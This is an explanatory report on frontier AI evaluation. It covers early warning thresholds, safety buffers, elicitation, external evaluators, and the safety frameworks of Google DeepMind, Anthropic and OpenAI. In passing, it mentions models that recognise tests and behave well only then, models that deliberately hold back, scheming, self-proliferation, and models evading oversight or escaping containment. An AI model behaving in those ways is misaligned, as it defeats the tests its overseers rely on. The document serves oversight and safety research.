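# Early Warning Tests and Outside Expertise in Evaluating Frontier AI Models

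## What early warning tests and external evaluators are for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers set an early warning test to trigger before a model has a dangerous capability, so that they have some time to prepare. External evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer who test a model themselves or review the developer's assessment.

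Developers have to test a frontier model to find out much of what it can do, because they don't specify all its abilities in advance. They choose the data, the design, the amount of computation and the training procedure, and the abilities come out of training. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, noted that developers often fail to foresee new abilities at the frontier, and that a company could therefore produce a model skilled at deception, hacking or weapons design without trying to.

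The same paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, political strategy and "self-proliferation", the ability of a model to copy itself elsewhere and keep running. Developers' working lists are shorter. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, named four domains for Google DeepMind: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions) as areas for outside testing. The discussion below focuses on biology and chemistry, cyber, and the automation of AI research, which pose rather different problems for a tester. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a test can closely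 resemble a real attack. A biological weapon also requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and a test of written answers doesn't cover any of these. Automated AI research does harm indirectly. Dragan and her co-authors worried that a model with this ability could spread models with other dangerous abilities, or speed up AI progress until it became unmanageable.

### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

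In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous, rather than just impressive, when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. He describes a gate, the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder made of the money, expertise, equipment and access that actor already has. AI can add rungs to that ladder. The same model may get a well-equipped laboratory over the gate but leave a novice near the ground, so a test result means little until evaluators specify which actor they are considering.

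Evaluators therefore start from a threat scenario, such as a person with little training trying to break into a hospital's network. Analysts divide the attack into steps (finding a weakness, writing code that exploits it, moving through the network unnoticed) and ask which steps stop such a person today. The developer uses the answer to set a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it says it needs stronger safeguards. In this case, the threshold might be a model that can carry a novice through those steps. Evaluators then test the model. Attacking a real hospital would be irresponsible, so they use a stand-in, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. Dragan and her co-authors describe two main kinds of safeguards: security measures that keep outsiders from stealing the model, and deployment measures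 that keep users from misusing it. A safety framework is the published policy in which a developer ties its capability thresholds to its safeguards.

Any of these steps can fail. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year or so of work, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area does not show how much the model would help in another. Experts in the field also need to check the tasks used as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Without a detailed scenario, evaluators cannot turn a score into a judgement about risk.

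A test that triggers only at the capability threshold can also leave a model without stronger safeguards for months after it crosses that threshold. Suppose a developer tests its models every two months and needs four months to put those safeguards in place. A model might cross the threshold the day after one test, go undetected until the next, and then lack the safeguards for four more months, for a total of six months of exposure. Keeping the model from the public during that time would remove only part of the risk, because someone could still steal it and the company's own staff may already be using it. Use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release, is called internal deployment.

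Developers set an alert threshold, a test result below the capability threshold that signals a model may be approaching it. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. In the example, the buffer must cover at least six months of progress and allow for the chance that the test understates what the model can do. Evaluators express the buffer as a difference in test performance, but its purpose is to give developers time, and the same difference gives them half as much time if models improve twice as fast.

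### Elicitation and uplift

The allowance for understatement is there because a model's first answer is rarely its best. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Shevlane and his co-authors give a harmless example from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Many months after the model was created, researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step before answering, though the model itself had not changed. Anyone who had tested it on arithmetic puzzles, for example, before that discovery would have recorded too low a score and couldn't have known from the score alone that it was too low.

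Of the ways to elicit what a model can do, prompting takes the fewest resources. The AI Security Institute also adjusts the settings that control how varied a model's answers are, trains the model further on the kind of task being tested, and builds software that gives it tools such as internet access or lets it retry. It tries to break through safeguards too, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. Testers don't need to do this if the developer gives them a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The institute does not claim to come close to the most a determined attacker might get out of a model. Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities if evaluators tune their methods on the test tasks, so they use separate tasks for tuning and testing.

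Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. A model may know a great deal about a subject and still give no uplift, because a textbook contains the same material or because the hard part of the task is something the model doesn't help with. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the ordinary tools. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, ran such a comparison on ordinary software work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In this randomised trial, experienced programmers worked on their own projects with and without the AI tools of early 2025, and took 19% longer with them. The result is specific to those tools and programmers, and later models may well do better. But it shows why evaluators study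 people using a model, since testing the model alone could not have revealed that the tools slowed the programmers down.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators cannot run one for every danger and every model. The British institute plans to begin with automated tests, which take a few days, and to move on to expert probing and human trials if the early results look worrying. The most intensive tier can take several weeks, which uses up some of the time the buffer provides.

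### The 2023 proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* was the first paper to set out two ideas together in full: that evaluation should serve as early warning, and that outsiders should have access to models alongside the company's own testers. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions, so developers were in part proposing constraints on themselves. Its examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it behaved in ways its developer did not intend. Under this rule, the developer must provide strong evidence that the model behaves well and strong controls on misuse, and cannot discount a dangerous ability just because the model seems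 well behaved.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing weaker models to get early warning of danger. Before a large training run, a developer already has earlier models and usually some small experimental ones. It can test these, try to forecast how the planned model will score, and then repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. The tests should span a wide range of difficulty, so that scores rise visibly as models come closer to being dangerous. If the results are worrying, the developer can look for the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model, or delay or pause the run. Shevlane and colleagues wanted companies to get used to the possibility of delays and pauses, and to avoid promising customers a release date.

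The paper recommends using three sources of evidence. The first is the developer's own evaluation, which the paper treats as irreplaceable because internal researchers know how the company built the model and have deeper access to it than outsiders who can only send it questions. The second is external researchers with access to the model, who can explore it or test particular properties. The third is external auditors, who judge, or help others judge, whether the company can safely release the model or train the next one. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), the blog post that introduced the paper, presents a blueprint in which the developer tests throughout and gives outsiders structured access before release.

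The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its own scheme. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, so forecasts from small models will miss them. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only during the test. Companies might also train models to pass the tests, by accident or on purpose. The paper cites Volkswagen, whose cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road, and suggests that auditors keep some tests private. It also calls the supply of outside auditors under-developed, warns that a passed test could give false comfort, and describes evaluation as necessary but not sufficient.

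### Four roles for an outsider

"External evaluation" now covers at least four jobs, which differ in what the outsider brings and in whose question the outsider answers.

Contracted specialists supply knowledge that the company lacks. For two of its 2025 releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI then used the scores in its assessment. Other specialists bring a finished test, as the biosecurity group SecureBio did with its test of virology skills.

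A government institute tests models on behalf of the state. It can draw on intelligence about real attackers that no company or charity holds, and its findings help officials prepare as well as the developer. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 during a limited period before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

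A reviewer of a developer's report examines the company's methods, evidence and reasoning, usually without repeating the experiments. OpenAI chose this arrangement for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The company had trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to critique its work instead. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

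An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems or staff. This is the newest role. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four organisations in November.

One body may hold several of these roles, even at the same company, and a headline about "independent testing" seldom makes clear which of them it means. The names that recur are these:

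- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, are able to do, and more recently whether they might take actions that no human intended.
- Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation, tests models for scheming, strategic deception and sabotage.
- Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks; its task at OpenAI, by the account in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is to find what the company's own alignment tests lack.
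- The UK AI Security Institute, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs tests to inform governments about the most capable systems.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is its American counterpart and tests models and their security with developers.

### What is in dispute

The disagreements in this field are about whether arrangements for testing and outside evaluation do what their designers hope. Hardly anyone argues that developers should not test their models or that outsiders should never evaluate them.

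One dispute is over whether warnings arrive in time. Early warning depends on abilities growing gradually enough for a lower score to precede a higher one, and on the company acting on the lower score. If an ability jumps between two tests, or if testers fail to elicit an ability that users later discover, the warning comes at the same time as the danger or after it. The opposite failure is saturation, where models may score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. Every new model then triggers the warning, and the company can't use the test to decide whether to believe it.

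Another disagreement is over whether outsiders find what insiders miss. Insiders know the model better and usually have more time with it, but outsiders bring other methods and have less reason to hope for a reassuring answer. The British institute expects independent tests to give a fuller picture than developers may reach alone, though it considers the science too young for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe. Which advantage matters more may depend on the danger being tested. A virologist can know something the company does not, while a general tester with a week's access may only repeat what the company's staff have already done.

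The last disagreement is over how much outsiders must see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Providing each has drawbacks for the developer, which has to protect trade secrets and some findings that would help an attacker. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the finished model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the most serious risks may arise during internal deployment, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. If that is right, outsiders have to examine the company as well as the model, and the developer has to decide how much internal access to give an organisation it does not control.

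## How an early warning is built

Whether a warning can arrive in time depends a good deal on choices the developer makes before testing begins. The developer picks tasks to stand in for the dangerous one, chooses which score counts as an alert, sets how often to test, works on elicitation, and decides how its staff will respond to an alert. A mistake in any of these choices shortens the warning, and the developer may not notice until it is too late to act.

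### From a dangerous task to an alert

In the hospital example, the capability threshold is a model that can carry a novice through a whole attack on the hospital's network. Evaluators test for this with a stand-in task, called a proxy, which here is an attack on a practice network with similar defences. To give early warning, a proxy must produce scores that start to rise well before a model is dangerous. If evaluators record only whether the model completed the whole attack, they may see failures for several generations of models and then a success, with no intermediate scores. If they record only whether it managed the easiest step, they will soon see only successes.

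Partial credit shows how far a model got on a task it failed. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning (roughly, whether a model can work out facts about itself and its surroundings and act on them). They split the self-proliferation tasks into milestones and gave credit for each one reached. When a model could not manage a step, a human expert helped, for instance by picking the best of several attempts, and the researchers used the amount of help to measure how far the model was from completing the task alone. A model that needs help at one step is much closer to working alone than a model that needs it at every step, though both would score zero without help. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities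 in Gemini 1.0, but flagged early signs.

Next, evaluators have to decide which test score to use as the alert threshold. They don't know exactly which score corresponds to the capability threshold, because nobody has a reference set of models that are just barely able to cause a catastrophe. Specialists might judge that a model which completes 80% of the practice attacks could carry a novice through a real one, and the developer might then set the alert at 50%. Chance also affects the result. On a test with 50 separate tasks, a model that would solve 55% of such tasks in the long run will still score below 50% about one time in five. To allow for this, evaluators can use more tasks, repeat the test, or lower the alert threshold.

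The developer can schedule tests by the calendar or by effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, adopting it on the same hardware doubles effective compute. Gains from hardware and method multiply. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three times the computation and three times the efficiency make a ninefold increase.

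An advantage of testing after each fixed multiple of effective compute is that tests come more often when progress speeds up. All three large developers began this way. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic chose fourfold, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold. But a schedule based on training compute would miss improvements that come without a new training run, such as those from better prompts or tools, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a three-month calendar interval.

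Evaluators need to put as much effort into elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, including those who will have months to experiment after release. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind commits to giving models appropriate scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and extra computation when answering, so that it tests the systems people are likely to build with the model. A terrorist group might work harder than the company's testers to get weapons advice out of a model, but Google doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. For its AI research threshold, it can therefore use evidence of how much its own research has sped up, alongside test scores.

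Finally, somebody has to act on an alert. A developer that waits for the score before deciding what it means will often make that decision close to a launch date, when it has a strong incentive to doubt the score. So the plan needs to specify who reviews the result, how long they have, and which safeguards they start to prepare. It should also cover what happens if the reviewers disagree or can't tell how close the model is to the capability the test warns about.

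### Cheap tests first, costly tests near the threshold

A cheap automated test can rule a danger out if it measures something that the dangerous task requires. A model that can't find well-known flaws in simple programs is very unlikely to find new ones in a defended hospital network, so evaluators can stop if it fails the easy version. A pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and the model may still be unable to put the parts together or to guide a beginner through them. To find out, evaluators need a realistic practice network, specialists who probe the model for days, or a controlled trial of people with and without the model, such as the one OpenAI ran on biology in 2024.

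A false alarm from a quick test takes up a few weeks of more careful investigation, but a missed danger may lead the developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. It therefore makes sense to set a low alert threshold on the quick test and accept more false alarms. In a hypothetical case, suppose a developer has ten new model versions in a year, an automated test takes two days per version, and a full investigation takes six weeks. Investigating every version would take sixty weeks. If the automated test clears eight of the ten, the developer spends twenty days on automated tests and twelve weeks investigating the other two.

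When Google DeepMind updates a model it has already assessed, it may run light-weight versions of its tests to confirm that the updated model is still below a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar two-stage design. The company sets "indicator thresholds", which are scores on its automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A model that reaches an indicator threshold becomes a candidate for a "deep dive", which can include probing by experts or laboratory studies.

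A simple test can rule out danger only if the skill it tests is necessary for causing harm. A model that is poor at finding flaws might do well with a specialised program that finds them for it, and evaluators who left out that program would wrongly clear the model. They would also wrongly clear a model that failed because it refused or deliberately held back. The method stops working once models pass the simple tests. Anthropic described this difficulty in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

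### How much time a buffer provides

A short formula combines these choices. Let *b* be the safety buffer, written as a multiple of effective compute. If *b* is 6, a model at the alert threshold needs six times its present effective compute to reach the capability threshold. Let *g* be the monthly growth rate of effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so effective compute grows by a factor of exp(*gt*) in *t* months. The buffer runs out when exp(*gt*) equals *b*, after ln(*b*)/*g* months.

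The developer can't use all of those months. In the worst case, it loses a full testing interval of *d* months before it sees the alert. Running that test and deciding what it means takes another *e* months. The usable warning time is what remains:

*W* = ln(*b*)/*g* − *d* − *e*

*W* must be longer than the time the developer needs to prepare its safeguards. The table below uses invented inputs to show how sensitive the answer is to each one.

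| Case (invented inputs) | Growth per year | Buffer *b* | Testing interval *d* | Testing and decision *e* | Usable warning *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10-fold | 6 | 3 months | 1 month | 5.3 months |
| Faster growth | 100-fold | 6 | 3 months | 1 month | 0.7 months |
| Weak elicitation | 10-fold | 3 | 3 months | 1 month | 1.7 months |
| Faster growth and weak elicitation | 100-fold | 3 | 3 months | 1 month | −1.1 months |
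| Less frequent tests | 10-fold | 6 | 6 months | 1 month | 2.3 months |

In the starting case, tenfold growth a year makes *g* equal to ln(10)/12, or about 0.19. The buffer of 6 then lasts about 9.3 months. Testing and deciding take four of those months, which leaves 5.3 months of warning. A developer that needs four months to prepare would be ready with a little over a month to spare. Hundredfold growth a year doubles *g*, so the buffer lasts only about 4.7 months. Testing and deciding still take four months, which leaves about 0.7 months of warning.

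Weak elicitation makes the real buffer smaller than the developer believes. Suppose evaluators elicit so little of a model's capability that it appears to have half its true effective compute. When it triggers the alert, it is only a factor of 3 from the capability threshold, but the developer believes the factor is 6. The warning falls to 1.7 months, and nothing in the test results would reveal the mistake. If effective compute also grows a hundredfold a year, *W* is negative and the warning comes about a month after the threshold is crossed.

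A developer can also rearrange the formula to find the buffer it needs. If preparing safeguards takes *s* months, *b* must be at least exp(*g*(*d* + *e* + *s*)). With tests every three months, a month to decide and four months to prepare, tenfold annual growth requires a buffer of about 4.6, and hundredfold growth requires about 21.5. With such a large buffer, the alert would come when models were still far from dangerous, and perhaps on tasks so easy that a high score is weak evidence about performance on the dangerous one. Shortening the preparation is often better, because a developer that has most of its safeguards ready before any alert can manage with a much smaller *W*.

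The formula assumes that effective compute grows steadily and that ability rises fairly smoothly with it. If an ability appears suddenly, *b* has no useful value. Evaluators also have to estimate *b*, because a test gives them a score and the buffer is a multiple of compute. They can test several models of known effective compute, see how the score rises with compute, and estimate how many times more compute it takes to get from the alert score to the score they associate with danger. They usually have no model that reaches the second score, so they have to extrapolate.

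### When a test misses

Besides the delay caused by the testing schedule, real tests can miss abilities that are present. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this problem. In the model, the danger of AI systems changes over time, and tests detect it at a limited rate. Governments and developers never see the true level of danger, so they base their policies on an estimate drawn from what the tests have found. For example, they might require new safeguards when the estimate crosses a threshold.

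In simulations by Bova and his co-authors, testing fails in two ways. The estimate can be biased, so that decision makers think AI systems are less dangerous than they are. It can also lag, crossing the policy threshold after the true level of danger does. They trace both failures to competition between developers and to uncertainty about how abilities will develop, which makes it hard to know which tests to build next.

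A much cruder calculation than theirs shows how quickly missed detections shorten a warning. Suppose each round of tests independently has the same chance *p* of finding the ability. Missed detections then delay the warning by an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* rounds. If the developer tests every three months and *p* is 80%, the average delay is a quarter of a round, or about three weeks. At 50% it is a full round, which would cut the 5.3 months of warning in the starting case to 2.3. At 25% it is three rounds, or nine months, and on average the warning comes after the threshold is crossed.

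Repeated rounds of testing may not be independent. If evaluators missed an ability by bad luck, another round will probably find it. But if they missed it because nobody on the team knew the right way to prompt the model, the next round may fail for the same reason. In that case, a different team with different methods may help more than repeating the test.

The theoretical model is limited because it puts danger on one scale, although a system can be well ahead in cyberattacks and well behind in biology. Its simulations also use detection rates that Bova and his co-authors assumed, so they show how a warning could fail but not how often real evaluators miss a dangerous ability. To measure that, researchers would need cases in which they already knew an ability was present, for example because they had trained a model to have it and hide it from testers.

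### Google DeepMind: alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its first framework, from May 2024, included "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one. By the September 2025 version (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025), these tests had explicit alert thresholds. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the tests and thresholds and lets the company base an alert on expert assessments and other information as well as test results.

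Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This condition is weaker than the one in the formula, because a buffer exactly as long as the testing interval would meet it. In the worst case, the model would then already be at the critical level by the next test, leaving no time to prepare. The company says it may test more often or move the alert if progress becomes too fast for its buffer. It doesn't give the buffer's size, so readers can't calculate *W*.

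The schedule has also changed since 2024, when the company aimed to test at fixed multiples of effective compute and every three months. Under version 3.1, it carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the model that is materially more capable if the gain could undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The company also applies its risk process to checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in development. But external release is the only fixed deadline, and staff may already be using the model by then.

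When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level, with internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will involve stronger safeguards. In the 2025 text, if the model was still quite far from the critical level, the plan could add further tests. In version 3.1, it can include changing the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the original test turned out to be too easy. But a company under pressure to release could use the same provision to dismiss a valid warning, and outsiders could tell which had happened only if the company published its reasons.

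Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google DeepMind updated for the new version, presents them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Unlike an alert threshold, a tracked level marks a danger in its own right. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. It reaches the tracked level when it helps them enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

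The other tracked level concerns "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can discover enough about where it is running, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risks, including those from high-risk internal uses. It has no tracked level yet for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, so the alert threshold is the only lower marker for those.

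This design is hard to apply to AI research. One of the critical levels is a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" so much that progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Tests run before anyone uses a new model cannot establish that. The company would have to track its own rate of progress, and by the time it could measure a clear acceleration, it would already have reached the level. An alert therefore has to rely on earlier signs, such as how much research work staff already hand over to models.

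An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. The framework's text supports this finding, since it leaves Google DeepMind to decide where to set the alert, whether the buffer is adequate, whether the remaining risk is acceptable and when to involve outsiders.

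### Anthropic: from a sixfold buffer to a written argument

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained the most explicit numbers. The company would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months, design its tests with a sixfold buffer, and use 1% of compute for elicitation. It also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

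Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while evaluators worked, but the margin was thin. If a model crossed the alert threshold just after one test, it could grow fourfold before the next, leaving room for only 1.5-fold growth before the buffer ran out. That growth would take about two months at a tenfold annual rate and about one month at a hundredfold rate, and running tests and making decisions would use up some of that time. The three-month rule would have brought the next test forward when growth was slow, so the margin would often have been wider in practice.

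In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported several lapses in following it. The company had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't confidently predict the buffer, and it had relied on rough predictions and observation. Anthropic judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal. The failure to establish the buffer matters most for an early warning system, because the company didn't know how much warning it had in that domain.

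The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold figure and the 1% rule. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval pushed its teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing. In the table above, the longer interval removes three months of warning, but better elicitation can more than make up for that if it prevents the real buffer from shrinking by half. The same version replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic made this change because it thought predefined tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early.

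Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, in force from July 2026, has no compute-based testing interval and no numerical buffer. It keeps capability thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and for automated research. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one could describe the situation seven months earlier. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would have risen nearly fourfold in that time.

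Extra updates can close part of this gap. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. The second requirement covers internal deployment, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

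The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It promises to delay development as needed if it clearly leads and has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold. It makes the same promise if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. In other situations it may pause but does not commit to doing so.

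The case for this looser design is that the old one used numbers that were more precise than the science could support, as the missing buffer showed. But a number gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic could report that it had missed its buffer because the old design set a specific figure, sixfold. An outside reader of a Risk Report has to judge whether an argument is good, which takes more expertise and information.

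Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write even a single trigger. The company will consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so a baseline of ninefold annual growth in effective compute would become about 81-fold.

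The words "or expects" make this a partly forward-looking trigger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on them in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold based on what it expected of future models. Reviewers at METR already call the threshold an early warning in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which leaves room for an alert threshold.

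In July 2026 Anthropic also settled how the second test applies when AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. If overall progress were steady but would have been far slower without AI, the company would not consider the test met, because the trend might simply continue. This keeps the focus on runaway acceleration, which the company most wants to detect. However, a slowdown elsewhere, such as in the supply of chips, could keep the test from being met while models took over more and more of the research. If the slowdown then ended, the acceleration could follow quickly.

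### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its Preparedness Framework and the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, set out two capability levels in April 2025. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open up unprecedented routes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026 about a model the company placed at the Critical level, describes what that level means for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing it at each stage.

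A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. If OpenAI learns only at the end of testing that a model is High, it can hold back the release while it finishes the safeguards, and it loses mostly time on the market. Holding back the release isn't enough at Critical, because the model already exists and the risk begins inside the company. The formula therefore matters most for Critical, where the developer needs the warning before or during training.

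OpenAI's High capability level can serve as advance notice of Critical, much as a tracked level does at Google DeepMind. But OpenAI defined the levels by their dangers and didn't space them to allow a certain number of months between them. If models improve quickly, a developer could reach Critical before it has finished preparing for it. Below High, the indicator thresholds on automated tests act as the alert.

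OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November it had described, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a process with three stages: research in closed-off environments, practical use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage, and the company judges whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

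Tying reviews to stages makes the warning depend less on the calendar and puts a review before internal deployment, which a schedule built around public release might not do. A model can still gain ability within a stage, through further training or better tools, so the company also needs to notice changes between reviews. It does this for containment by continuously having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed-off research environments.

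### Signals from before the model exists

All the tests described so far require an existing model. To get a longer warning, a developer has to look for signs of danger before it builds the dangerous model, for example in smaller models, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed. It trains a series of models with increasing amounts of computation, plots their results, and extends the curve to the amount it plans to use for the larger model.

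In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted what share of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But the report describes another task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Training loss is easy to extrapolate because it falls smoothly. The success rate of an attack is much harder to extrapolate when every step must succeed. If a task has ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about a third of the time. A tester who recorded only completed attacks would see a sudden jump even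 though the ability behind each step had improved gradually, which is another reason to record milestones.

Checkpoints give a later but more direct signal, because they come from the model the developer is actually building. However, an unfinished model often can't follow instructions well or use tools, and it may score badly for that reason alone. Evaluators can give a checkpoint some of the later training before they test it, but this costs money, and the checkpoint may still be less capable than the finished model. Early checkpoints are less informative when more of a model's ability comes from the last stages of training.

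Forecasts can reach further ahead. Phuong and her co-authors commissioned professional forecasters to predict when future models would reach particular scores on their tests. A developer can compare these dates with the time it needs to build safeguards, and start work before any model comes near the alert threshold. Forecasters can also consider factors that a curve fitted to past models leaves out, such as planned spending on chips or a new training method. But these forecasters had very little history to go on, since the tests were new and covered only one generation of Gemini models. Even a perfect forecast of when a model will pass a test is a warning of danger only if passing that test means the model is dangerous.

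## OpenAI's 2024 biology study as a worked case

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published on 31 January 2024, was an early attempt to connect a test result to a real danger. It describes a trial in which 100 people, half of them with help from GPT-4, answered questions about making biological weapons. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would show with reasonable confidence when a model gave people better access to such information than the internet already did. GPT-4 had already been on sale for about ten months, so the trial came too late to inform its release, but OpenAI planned to use what it learned when testing later models.

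### The design

A model could make known biological threats accessible to more people, or it could help someone devise a new one. OpenAI tested for the first risk, which it considered more immediate because language models are good at combining existing information. It used human participants instead of an automated quiz because a person can rephrase a question, correct the model's mistakes and follow up on a useful answer.

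Fifty of the participants had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Everyone completed five written tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They worked under supervision and had five hours to finish. Half finished within a little over three hours, and two ran out of time.

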